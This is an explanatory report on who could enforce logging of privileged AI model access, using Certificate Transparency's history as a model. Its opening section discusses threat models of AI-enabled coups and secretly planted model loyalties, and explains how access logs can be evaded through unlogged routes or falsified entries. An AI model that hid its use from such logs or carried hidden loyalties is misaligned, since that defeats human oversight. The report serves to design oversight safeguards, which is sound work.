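# Whether chipmakers, cloud hosts or AI developers could enforce AI access logging, and the power they would gain

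## What is an AI access log, and why does it need someone who can refuse?

An AI access log records who used an AI model, when, and with what privileges. It need not include the conversations themselves. The entries that matter most concern privileged access, in which insiders or officials use a model with fewer restrictions or stronger capabilities than the public gets. An engineer who runs a copy of a model without its safety guardrails has privileged access, and so does a general whose staff use an unreleased model.

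*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists the fields that compliance guidance calls for in a log entry when an AI agent, a program that acts through software tools, does sensitive work. They include the agent's identity, the human who authorised it, the data it read, the operation it performed and the time. The guidance also calls for the system to write each entry as the event happens, rather than reconstruct it afterwards. Deciding what to record is easier than getting people to record it, especially those with the most to hide.

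### Whom the log would check

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the main reason for wanting such a log. It assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. According to the paper, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Such people have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse. AI systems that can do those jobs would remove that obstacle.

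The three researchers identify three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty. Leaders could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey them alone.
- Secret loyalty. Someone could build AI systems with a hidden allegiance. A chief executive might have an obedient AI workforce plant it in the next generation of models, which would plant it in their successors, until it reached military systems.
- Exclusive access. A few people could keep for themselves the strongest capabilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack.

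An access log helps most against exclusive access, because a plotter who works with a model that nobody else has needs to keep that work hidden. It could also help investigators find the sessions in which somebody planted a secret loyalty. It helps little against singular loyalty, because a president who openly orders that military robots obey the president isn't hiding anything a log would reveal.

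Existing proposals for AI safeguards include logging. Forethought recommends that AI projects log internal use and review it alongside each user's role and duties, because some misuse shows up only across many sessions. It suggests that staff might access models without guardrails only through interfaces that log and monitor their use. It also wants trusted outsiders to know who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI models, lists tamper-proof logging under "AI infrastructure security", alongside access controls and insider-threat programmes. Most of the logs it describes there track changes to a model: who approved a deployment, how staff transformed the training data, and who updated the filters that screen that data. Elsewhere, the report discusses logging everyday interactions as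 a way to monitor a model that may already be compromised.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to power, but expects some to survive because no single party can remove them. An access log may not be one of these if the chief executive's own staff run it on machines the chief executive controls.

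### How the web logs its certificates

The web had a similar problem with trusted insiders. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs proof that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. That proof is a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), a company that issues certificates after checking that the applicant controls the site. The browser accepts the signature because the CA is on a list that comes with the browser or the operating system. This list and the maker's rules for getting and staying on it are called a root program.

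The weakness of this arrangement is that any CA on the list can vouch for any site. A hacked or dishonest CA can give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name, and the bank may never find out. In 2011 hackers broke into the CA DigiNotar. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) attributes the creation of Certificate Transparency (CT) to that attack. CT is a system of public append-only logs in which CAs record web certificates. An append-only log is structured so that anyone who checks it can detect whether an old entry has been removed or altered.

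In the routine that the Certificate Transparency project describes, the CA sends a preliminary version of a certificate to a log before issuing the final one. The log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours. The CA attaches the SCT to the finished certificate, the website presents both to the browser, and the browser checks them. The bank, or a monitoring service, watches the logs for certificates the bank never requested. More generally, an SCT is one kind of log receipt, a log's signed promise that it has recorded an entry or will do so. The browser is one kind of relying party, which means whoever must decide whether to accept something.

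Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) stresses that the receipt a browser sees is only a promise to log the certificate. A dishonest CA could obtain receipts from dishonest log operators who then left the certificate out of the published log, and the browser would still accept it. Later audits may catch the cheating, but by then the impostor has had some use of the certificate.

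A log also doesn't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification of the system by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says that logs let the people concerned detect a bad certificate but leave the response to them. To get CAs to take part, the plan was for browsers to eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs, which Google's Chrome later did. The specification adds that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, so the logging half of CT could carry over to AI access fairly directly. The refusing half is harder to carry over, and a small example shows why the log is not much use without it.

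### Three entries and a missing fourth

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a changed text gives, for practical purposes, a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H( h(i−1), entry i )

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too complex to work out by hand. This example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry written as a number, and keeps the last three digits. The entry's number consists of a two-digit staff number, the hour, and a 1 for ordinary privileges or a 9 for a model without guardrails. The chain starts from 100, and employee 07 is the chief executive.

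| Entry | Use of the model | As a number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee 12, 09:00, ordinary | 12091 | 7 × 100 + 12091 = 12791 | 791 |
| 2 | Employee 07, 14:00, no guardrails | 07149 | 7 × 791 + 7149 = 12686 | 686 |
| 3 | Employee 31, 16:00, ordinary | 31161 | 7 × 686 + 31161 = 35963 | 963 |

After the third entry an outside auditor writes down the last fingerprint, 963.

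Suppose the chief executive now wants the second entry to look harmless and has someone change its final 9 to a 1, making it 07141. The auditor recalculates and gets 7 × 791 + 7141 = 12678, so the second fingerprint is 678 instead of 686. This changes the next calculation to 7 × 678 + 31161 = 35907, so the chain ends in 907. That doesn't match the 963 in the auditor's note, which shows that the log was altered.

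The auditor's note matters because whoever controls the log could alter the entry, recalculate everything after it and present a valid chain ending in 907. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI systems used in genetic design, notes that its own release has this weakness, since the same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it. Whoever controls the log could also cut entries off the end, since the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Both kinds of tampering can be detected if someone else holds the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, greatly reduced the data such checks need. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with an ordinary hash chain, but takes 3 kilobytes with their tree of hashes. CT's logs use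 essentially the same kind of tree.

Suppose nobody changes the three entries, but at 22:00 the chief executive uses the unguarded model again, this time through a route that does not write to the log. The auditor recalculates the fingerprints and gets 791, 686 and 963. The last one matches the note, the count is still three, and every check passes. If the software had logged the fourth use, the last fingerprint would have been 970, but nobody ever calculated that number, so the auditor cannot tell that an entry is missing.

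A log is tamper-evident if changes to its entries can be detected, and complete if it records every event it should. Hash chains can make a log tamper-evident, but no improvement in the cryptography will let them make it complete. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two possible histories. In one, a company did only what its log shows. In the other, it also did something forbidden and left that out of the log. The entries, the signatures and the fingerprints held by outside parties are identical in both, so no sound test that reads only those records can certify that the company did nothing forbidden. Designers of logging systems tend to acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) names completeness as a non-goal, and *AuditWeave* (2026) assumes that events are logged honestly.

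Experiments support the proof. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's control software, then made the software write false entries. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. An unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used tool, saved records that lacked some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs.

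### From detecting to refusing

A second record kept by someone else can expose entries missing from the first. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of what passed between the agent software and the model. In one test, comparing the ledger with the agent's record caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. That is strong evidence for keeping a second record, but the ledger worked because the researchers ran the environment and could see all the traffic. A chief executive who can copy a model to other machines can use it there without the ledger recording it. Even when a second record reveals the missing use, it does so afterwards, which may be too late if the use was part of a coup.

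A stricter arrangement blocks each use until it has been recorded. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a gatekeeper that rules on each action an AI agent wants to take. It writes its decision to a hash chain before it answers, and if it cannot write, it gives no permission. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of the system in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and found no delivered decision missing from the chain. In a weakened version that answered before the record was safely on disk, crashes erased the records of seven delivered decisions over five runs, yet every chain still passed verification. Under the strict rule, a broken log also halts legitimate work, and on Shaw's laptop one customer's log could keep up with only about 58 decisions a second.

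When that system's gatekeeper gives no answer, a setting determines whether the agent's action stops or goes ahead with a note that it ran unchecked. By default the action goes ahead, and the customer has to choose the stricter setting. That default is reasonable for a company guarding against its own crashes. The main difficulty for a log meant to check the company's leaders is that those leaders control the setting.

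So the refusal has to come from somebody those people cannot overrule. Publicity alone is a poor substitute. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, reports the criticism that releasing information does not by itself penalize anyone. It cites research on English local authorities, where accountability weakened after published datasets replaced formal audits.

The enforcer is the party that refuses service or acceptance when a user shows no valid log receipt, and its power to stop a use by refusing is a veto. A veto works only where the user cannot get around it, so the best place for an enforcer is a chokepoint, a supplier or gateway that many others must go through and cannot quickly replace. The veto's strength depends on the enforcer's leverage, which is the share of the other party's business that depends on the enforcer and that the other party cannot move elsewhere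 in time.

On the web, browsers can enforce logging because a certificate has no value until a browser accepts it. AI use inside a company has no obvious counterpart, because a model on the company's own computers will answer the chief executive whether or not any outsider has seen a receipt. Someone would have to take on the browser's role, and there are three main candidates. Chipmakers could in principle design processors to require a receipt before running a model, and to show that they had done so through attestation, a signed statement by hardware about what software it is running. Cloud hosts, which rent out the data-centre computing on which AI models are trained and run, could cut off a customer that does not log. Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, could require logging of themselves and of one another.

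Whether AI access logging is worth building depends on who could refuse unlogged use, even by a head of state or the enforcer's own best customer, and on what that party would gain. A company that can block unlogged use can probably also block logged use for its own reasons, so its veto might add to the concentration of power that the logs are meant to check.

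## How did Chrome make certificate logging compulsory, and what made that possible?

Google made certificate logging compulsory in stages. Chrome's first rule, in January 2015, covered one kind of certificate and carried a mild penalty. In July 2018, Chrome began to block sites whose new certificates lacked log receipts. Apple adopted a similar rule that October, and Mozilla did so in 2025.

### From one kind of certificate to all of them

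The break-in at DigiNotar in July 2011 produced more than 500 known fake certificates, which someone used to intercept traffic from Iran, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted CAs, but website owners still had no way to spot fake certificates from other CAs. Google opened the first CT log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates its web crawler had found. In June, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, published the design as RFC 6962. DigiCert, a large CA, opened the first log outside Google in September.

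The standard did not require anyone to log certificates. Google announced its first penalty for unlogged certificates that same September, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019). The penalty applied to extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA runs extra checks on the organisation behind the site. Chrome displayed that organisation's name beside the site's address, but from 1 January 2015 it left the name out if the certificate lacked receipts. Visitors got no warning and the connection still worked, according to the Certificate Transparency documentation for Chromium, the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome. Google also shipped Chrome with a list of EV certificates that were already in the logs, and exempted them from the penalty.

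The next stage followed a scandal that the logs exposed. In 2015 Google found a preliminary certificate for google.com that it had never ordered, according to Opera's *Misissued certificates*. The issuer, a large American CA called Symantec, admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers found several more after a few minutes' work in the logs. A further audit by Symantec found another 164, along with 2,458 certificates for domains that had never been registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and this time Chrome would treat any unlogged certificate as untrusted.

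In October 2016 Google extended the plan to every publicly trusted CA. *Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) set October 2017 as the starting date and invited objections over the following three months. Google later moved the date to April 2018. In February 2018 it told all the CAs it knew of that any certificate issued after 30 April would need receipts, and that visitors to a site without them would see a full-page warning (notice reproduced in O'Brien, 2018, *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*). Certificates issued earlier could be used until they expired. Chrome began blocking sites only with version 68, which most users received from about 24 July (O'Brien, 2018, *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London*).

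Apple's rule covered certificates issued after 15 October 2018. Mozilla took much longer. Keeler (2025) announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, on 4 February 2025, that Firefox 135 would refuse certificates without enough receipts, which essentially meant two.

Throughout this period, a CA broke no rule by issuing an unlogged certificate. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, the certificate failed to work in Chrome, but DigiCert let customers keep certificates out of the logs if they wanted to hide a domain name. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA on Chrome's list, since 15 June 2026, to submit the preliminary version of each certificate to at least one recognised log before issuing the final version. DigiCert (2026) scheduled the end of its opt-out for 1 June and told customers that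 final versions must be logged too, although Chrome's policy only recommends logging them.

One log is enough to satisfy the root program, but Chrome itself requires receipts from two logs with different operators, or from three logs if the certificate lasts longer than 180 days.

The 2026 rule covers certificates that no browser ever sees, such as those a CA issues for testing. Chrome cannot block a certificate that never reaches it, so Google has given up the main advantage of its earlier method here. Somebody has to find the breach before Google can demand a public explanation or remove the CA from its list. Enforcement therefore depends a good deal on CAs reporting their own breaches. When Let's Encrypt, another large CA, missed a different requirement of the same policy with the same starting date, it disclosed the failure itself, according to the incident report by aaron (2026).

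### What the rollout did to web traffic

Stark and her co-authors provide the best evidence on how the stages up to 2018 worked. Six of the eight worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, which delivers other companies' websites to visitors, so the people running the rollout were also assessing it. But few outsiders could have collected the data.

They drew on usage statistics from Chrome, which then had over two billion installations, and on more detailed certificate error reports from users who had agreed to send them. Those reports recorded which site had failed and whether the user clicked past the warning. To study websites rather than traffic, the team took the January 2018 records of Google's web crawler and checked them against three lists: the 10,000 most popular sites as ranked by the service Alexa, about 1.9 million sites from a public report on Chrome users' browsing, and about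 459,000 from the HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built. They also analysed the contents of 36 logs and read 75 threads in Chrome's help forum.

In the week ending 1 February 2018, three months before the general rule, 63.2% of encrypted web connections had receipts that met Chrome's policy. At that point Chrome would have penalised only 15% of connections if they had lacked receipts. Roughly three-quarters of the compliant connections were therefore to sites that faced no penalty yet, which seems to count against the view that browsers forced logging on the web.

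The data on websites partly explain it. Stark and colleagues checked each compliant site's certificate for features that might account for its receipts. The table shows the percentage of compliant sites on each list with each feature, and a site can have more than one.

| Feature of the certificate | Alexa top 10,000 | Chrome users' sites | HTTP Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained by Cloudflare | 42.4% | 26.6% | 42.5% |
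| Issued by Symantec | 26.8% | 37.7% | 30.8% |
| Extended validation | 13.4% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| Issued by GlobalSign | 10.3% | 12.3% | 9.4% |

Chrome already required receipts for EV and Symantec certificates. GlobalSign, another CA, started adding receipts to everything it issued in autumn 2017 because it knew the general rule was coming. Existing or expected browser rules could therefore account for up to half of the compliant sites in the Alexa list. No browser required receipts for most of the sites Cloudflare served, but it logged their certificates anyway. Going by the study's percentages, that decision covered roughly 1,700 of the 10,000 most popular sites, and their owners didn't have to do anything. All of this is inferred from certificates, since nobody asked the owners or the CAs for their reasons.

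The general rule caused little disruption after it took effect. In the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required receipts on 42.6% of encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those had them. That left about one in 470 of all encrypted connections for Chrome to block. The ten sites that caused the most logging errors that week all had certificates with no receipts, and eight of the sites belonged to governments.

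Mistaken settings had caused problems at an earlier stage. Symantec let customers remove the full domain name from what it sent to the logs, an option meant for private internal sites. Several large public websites turned it on by accident, and Chrome rejected those sites' receipts when the Symantec rule reached most of its users in September 2016. Logging errors made up 1.2% of all certificate errors that week and 0.3% five weeks later. The damage was small and the cause easy to trace because only one CA was affected.

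Users reacted less well than websites did. In the week ending 2 July 2018, they clicked past 47.8% of logging warnings, compared with 28.0% of all certificate warnings that could be bypassed. The September figures were similar, at 49.0% and 28.2%. The warning pages look almost identical, so their design can't explain the gap, and the researchers left the cause open. In the help forum, 19% of threads mentioned that the blocked site worked in another browser. One user had downloaded a rival to Chrome, "which im starting to like". Many of these complaints came from a fault in outdated copies of Chrome that rejected properly logged sites, so they show how people respond when Chrome blocks a site, but not how often it did so correctly.

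According to the study, the error rate was low partly because few organisations had to act. A CA that adds receipts to its certificates does so for all its customers at once. Key pinning, an earlier security measure, instead relied on each site owner to tell browsers which cryptographic keys to expect. Owners found it hard to set up correctly, few adopted it, and Google decided to drop it from Chrome. According to the same study, CT probably would not have spread without investment from Google and Cloudflare.

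### How far Google acted alone

Google, whose Chrome browser was dominant, decided on its own to make certificate logging compulsory, but it listened to many people about the timetable and the practical arrangements.

In May 2016, Google told the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers meet, that it was going slowly so that everyone involved could gain experience, but gave no date for the general rule (CA/Browser Forum, *New CT Policy for Chrome Published*, 2016). Once there was a date, Google held a two-day conference in February 2017 with 55 people from CAs, log operators, other browser makers, universities and the US government's certificate system. Two months later, it postponed the rule. Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, gave support for other browsers as the main reason and also mentioned the concerns of log operators and the needs of businesses. Google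 has continued to consult CAs. Before it revised its root program in February 2025, it sent them a draft and changed the text after 19 of them returned 98 comments (Chrome Root Program, *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64*, 2025).

The industry did not unite against the requirement. The PKI Consortium, an association of CAs, applauded the decision within weeks in *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016). In early 2018, Entrust's *Chrome Requires CT After April 2018* (2018) described CAs, log operators and makers of monitoring tools as having worked together towards the requirement, and asked only for the exact date.

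Google conceded less on what had to be logged. Public logs reveal the names of internal websites, and some CAs had customers who wanted those names kept secret. A GlobalSign representative asked whether a CA could log the certificate of a subordinate CA restricted to certain domains, instead of logging every certificate the subordinate issued. Sleevi said no. Entrust's representative asked what else a customer could do. The answer was to use a private CA, which outside browsers would not trust, or to switch off Chrome's check on the organisation's own machines. Anyone who wanted an exception was to bring the case to the IETF. Another participant understood that the Chrome team would then decide whether to accept the reasons.

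The timing of the CAs' work is the best evidence that the deadline drove it. They had over fifteen months' notice of the EV rule, yet most began adding receipts to EV certificates only in the month before it took effect. Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory* reports that Let's Encrypt was only starting to add receipts to all its certificates as the April 2018 deadline arrived. In March 2018 GlobalSign, one of the earlier CAs to start, was still fixing receipts that failed because its final certificates listed some items in a different order from the preliminary ones. Ordinary engineering must explain some of the delay, but it is hard to believe that a recommendation without a date would have produced the same rush. Consultation helped by making the rule workable and probably reducing opposition to it.

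### What an enforcer needs

Chrome's success depended on a position that few organisations hold. Five features of that position seem to have mattered, and they can serve as conditions for enforcing any log.

1. The enforcer sees each event that the log should record. An impostor posing as a bank has to show the browser a certificate, so the very thing that needs logging passes in front of the enforcer.
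2. It can refuse at the moment of use. Chrome checks the receipts while the page loads, without contacting the log, and in September 2018 the check took about two thousandths of a second on average. An auditor who finds the gap a month later can only complain.
3. The log does not record the enforcer's own conduct. Chrome judges certificates that other companies issue. Google does run a CA of its own, but Apple's and Mozilla's browsers check that CA's certificates as well.
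4. The people it refuses cannot easily go around it. A CA whose certificates fail in Chrome can't persuade most of the bank's customers to install something else.
5. It loses little by refusing. CAs do not pay for Chrome, and a blocked website costs Google almost nothing unless the user blames the browser.

Chrome only partly meets the fourth condition. About half of the users who saw a logging warning clicked through it. People could also avoid Chrome's check by using another browser, including Firefox until 2025. Other products built on Chromium had the check switched off by default, because Google feared that their makers could not update the list of accepted logs fast enough. Chrome itself stops checking if it has gone 70 days without an updated list. The 2018 rule also relied on the date written on the certificate, so a dishonest CA could evade it by using an earlier date. The logs had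 already helped to show that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates.

Organisations can also exempt themselves. Certificates from the US government's own CA for internal websites began to fail in Chrome in July 2018. An official notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, told agencies to turn off Chrome's check for the affected sites on government-owned machines, and supplied the settings. One sample setting covered every address ending in .gov or .mil, although the notice advised agencies to list only the internal sites they used.

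None of these gaps did much harm to the system. Someone who clicks through a warning accepts their own risk of being deceived by an impostor, and only for that visit. An agency that exempts its own computers doesn't loosen Chrome's checks for anyone else. The CA still has to log its certificates, because they need to work for the millions of people who have made no exception. With an AI access log, the user may be the one trying to hide something, and exempting that user's own machines could be enough to keep a project secret.

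### When the threat is large enough

Even a well-placed enforcer may threaten a loss too small to change anyone's behaviour. If only one user in a thousand had a browser that refused unlogged certificates, CAs would have little reason to log them. A simple inequality describes how large the threatened loss must be.

Let s be the share of web users whose browsers refuse unlogged certificates. Let V be the yearly revenue that a CA would lose if every browser refused them, and c the yearly cost of logging, including any customers who leave because they want secrecy. If the CA doesn't log, it loses about s × V. If it does, it pays c. A CA that cares only about money will therefore log when

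s × V > c

Dividing both sides by V gives the break-even share, c / V. The CA gives in only when the refusing browsers have more than that share of users. s measures the browsers' leverage as enforcers, because a CA can't move those users to a different browser.

Suppose a large CA would lose $10 million a year if all browsers refused it, and that logging costs $400,000, so its break-even share is 4%. A small CA would lose only $500,000, but logging would still cost it $350,000 because much of the engineering doesn't depend on the number of customers. Its break-even share is therefore 70%. These figures are invented, although 60% is close to Chrome's actual share of browser use in 2018.

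| Share of users whose browsers refuse | Large CA's loss (logging costs $400,000) | Small CA's loss (logging costs $350,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $300,000: does not log | $15,000: does not log |
| 60% | $6,000,000: logs | $300,000: does not log |
| 75% | $7,500,000: logs | $375,000: logs |

A browser of Chrome's size is enough to get the large CA to log its certificates. The small CA holds out until a second browser, with another 15% of users, also requires logging. By this arithmetic, Google had a practical reason to care about other browsers' plans.

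If 49% of users click through the warnings, a 60% browser share has only the effect of about a 31% share. The large CA would still lose about $3.1 million by not logging, so it keeps logging. The small CA would lose only about $191,000, even with 75% of users covered by the rule, so it stops logging.

The formula also understates browsers' power by assuming that a CA whose certificates fail for 60% of visitors loses 60% of its revenue. A shop would be very unlikely to keep a certificate that turned away that many customers. It would switch to a competitor, and the CA would lose the whole fee. For customers like that, the loss approaches V long before s reaches 100%, so the small CA would log after all.

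The size of V depends on the penalty, which may be why Google's first rule had gaps. The penalty under that rule was losing the company name beside the address, which GlobalSign's representative told Google in 2016 was a minor matter for some customers. Losing the browser's trust was far more severe. Verizon's Cybertrust business went on issuing EV certificates without receipts inside them after January 2015. Stark and colleagues found 8,556 of its EV certificates in the logs, and 8,550 had no receipts inside. Symantec, which had far more EV customers, left receipts out of only 3.9% of its EV certificates. This fits the inequality but does not prove that either company reasoned this way.

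The inequality also explains the late rush. Before the deadline, no browser refuses unlogged certificates, so s is zero and logging earns the CA nothing. A sensible CA therefore starts just early enough to be ready. If it suspects that the browser may back down, it will also discount the threat. With an even chance that the rule never arrives, the small CA's expected loss at a 75% share falls from $375,000 to $187,500, and it does better to wait. Every postponement gives CAs some reason to bet that the rule will never arrive, which is a drawback of flexible deadlines.

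The bet can succeed only if blocking websites could lose the browser users, and it could, because people who can't reach a website may conclude that the browser is broken and install another. The number lost is roughly the browser's total users, multiplied by the share who meet a blocked page and by the share of those who then leave for good. Suppose a browser has a billion users and 1% of those who meet a blocked page leave. It would lose four million people if it started blocking when 40% of its users would be affected, but 100,000 if it waited until only 1% would be.

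In the first week measured in 2018, 36.8% of encrypted web connections lacked adequate receipts, and Chrome would have blocked all of them if it had required receipts for every certificate. By September, with older certificates exempt and most CAs ready, it was blocking about 0.2% of connections.

Chrome could not safely reject unlogged certificates until most CAs logged, and most CAs would not log until they believed Chrome would reject certificates that weren't logged. If all the CAs had held out together, Google might well have had to retreat. Introducing the requirement in stages broke this deadlock by keeping the risk to Chrome small at each step. Withholding a company name did not block any sites. The Symantec rule put pressure on only one CA, when it had little standing to object. By the time Google threatened to apply the rule to every CA, many had already built logging systems for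 EV certificates, and Cloudflare was logging certificates independently.

The first browser to require logging takes most of this risk. Firefox faced less of it because it followed Chrome and Safari. It had experimental code for checking receipts by 2018, but a performance problem kept the code switched off, and some Firefox developers doubted that the extra security justified the effort. When Firefox began to refuse certificates without receipts in 2025, Keeler could tell website owners that if their sites worked in Chrome and Safari, they should work in Firefox too.

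## What power did this give browser makers, and what has limited it?

A browser maker that can block a certificate for lacking log receipts can also block it for any other reason. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all have this power. Google's position is the strongest because Chrome is the most widely used browser and Google holds three other roles in the system that issues and checks certificates.

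### Google's four roles

Google decides what Chrome checks and what happens to a site that fails, and it can change those checks remotely. When it revised its rules on receipts in 2022, it set older copies of Chrome to stop checking receipts altogether (O'Brien, 2022, *Chrome CT Policy Update*). Those copies would otherwise have rejected certificates that the new rules allowed.

Google runs its own root program, so it decides which CAs Chrome trusts. For years Chrome mostly used the operating system's list, though Google reserved the right to overrule it. Google announced its own list in late 2020 and formally set up its root program in 2022.

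Google runs some of the logs that issue receipts. It also keeps the list of logs that Chrome accepts, which gives it more control than running the logs does. Google's policy requires a certificate to have receipts from two operators that are different "as recognized by Chrome", which means that Google's list has separate entries for them.

Google issues certificates through Google Trust Services, which supplies Cloudflare among others. Google therefore competes with other CAs that its root program can expel.

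A company that wants to sell certificates to websites has to satisfy Google's root program and get receipts from logs that Google has approved, and it may still lose customers to Google's own CA.

### Control of the logs

When Google first enforced logging, it required every certificate to carry at least one receipt from a log Google ran. O'Brien explains that the reason was that nobody yet knew how reliable logs would be when the whole web depended on them. The rule also made it harder for a dishonest CA to collude with log operators, since the CA would still need a receipt from Google.

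The rule forced every CA in the world to use Google's logs, and it gave Google a copy of every certificate that worked in Chrome. In *Security Research*, a thread on the forum of the CA Let's Encrypt, one commenter called the Google logs a single point of failure and recalled an outage in November 2018 that had stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates.

Google dropped the requirement for certificates issued from 15 April 2022 and replaced it with the two-operator rule, so that certificates would keep working if one operator failed or quit. O'Brien attributes the change to more reliable logs, faster ways to respond when a log fails, and a new auditing system, in which Google uses receipts seen by some copies of Chrome to check that logs recorded certificates as promised. The security company Hardenize expected the auditing to make it easier to see whether the logs were working correctly.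 No court or regulator forced the change. Google gave up the power once it had a technical substitute, but kept control of the list.

Firefox was the second browser to check receipts on non-Apple desktop computers, but Mozilla builds its list of accepted logs from Google's, so it relies on Google's judgement of which logs are sound. Many mobile apps also used Google's list, through software libraries that check receipts on the app's own connections. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists*, its terms do not permit any application other than Chrome to use the list to enforce logging. Google's stated reason is that such apps have broken badly several times when it updated the list for Chrome.

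Google announced in January 2026 how it would end the practice. It stopped adding new logs to the copies of the list that these libraries download. Logs retire as they age, so an app that keeps using a frozen copy will eventually reject every certificate. For apps that cannot update in time, Google added two "mimics" to the frozen copies. These imitation logs record nothing, and anyone can download the secret keys that sign their receipts. An app that accepts the mimics will keep working, but its check no longer proves anything. Google also planned deliberate outages of up to four hours each between July and November 2026 to alert developers it could not reach. In a reply to *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* (DeBlasio, 2026), Rob Stradling of the CA Sectigo thanked Google for the mimics and offered to put their receipts in customers' certificates.

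Google had a fair reason for the change, since every outside app that relied on the list made it harder for Google to remove a failing log. But it also leaves fewer parties checking receipts. Google advises app developers to rely instead on the phone's operating system, which means either Apple's system or Google's Android.

### Where researchers locate the power

In the survey of log-based transparency introduced earlier, Hicks concludes that power over CT is concentrated in browser makers, because only they can act when a log exposes a bad CA. Experts can also read the logs, but they can't make other people's browsers reject a certificate. Hicks bases this conclusion on an analysis of CT's design rather than on measurements, but the distrust cases below support it.

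*Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) found that the web depends on only a few lists of trusted CAs. The researchers took the 200 most common versions of browsers and other client programs from ten minutes of traffic at a large content delivery network, a company like Cloudflare, and identified the list of CAs behind 154 of them. They then collected 619 past versions of the lists kept by ten suppliers, including operating systems and programming tools. Nearly everything traced back to three root programs, run by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla.

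The sample was short and came from one company, and the team could not cover almost a quarter of the programs. The study also left out Chrome's own list, which Google was still introducing. That list has since become a fourth major root program, run by the company with the most widely used browser.

The suppliers that copied Mozilla's list copied it poorly, and some were almost two years behind. Others, including the Linux systems Debian and Ubuntu, went back to trusting Symantec certificates that Mozilla had partly rejected, because their list format could only mark a certificate authority as trusted or untrusted. Small root programs may add little independent judgement because many lack the staff to do more than copy.

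For *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp read more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and kept the 379 with good enough evidence that a CA had done something wrong. All but one dated from 2008 to early 2019. The researchers sorted them by type, cause and whether the CA had reported the problem itself.

Most of the incidents were mundane. Certificates had incorrectly filled-in fields in 39% of them, and software bugs caused 24% of all incidents. In 52 cases, or 14%, the CA knowingly broke a rule, for instance by backdating certificates or selling one that would let the buyer intercept traffic. CAs reported only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves.

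Serrano and colleagues also argue that the concentration of power in root programs contributed to some incidents. They didn't count root-program power as a cause, so their statistics can't test this. They worry that a root program can end a CA's business on its own decision, and that since it usually belongs to a browser maker, it acts as "judge, jury and executioner". But they also worry that a root program that removes a CA alone may lose users, so a badly behaved CA can survive if the programs disagree. The distrust of Symantec and of Entrust suggests that the outcome depends on the CA's size.

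### Expelling a large CA

Symantec was harder to act against, because its certificates made up more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. It was already required to log everything it issued, as described earlier, when Google proposed on 23 March 2017 to phase out trust in all its existing certificates, limit new ones to nine months and stop showing company names from its extended-validation certificates.

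Google said it acted because Symantec had let at least four outside organisations cause certificates to be issued without supervising them properly, and had been slow to disclose what went wrong. Google said an initial count of 127 improper certificates had grown to at least 30,000. Symantec strongly disagreed with the allegations, eWeek reported at the time, and admitted only to the 127.

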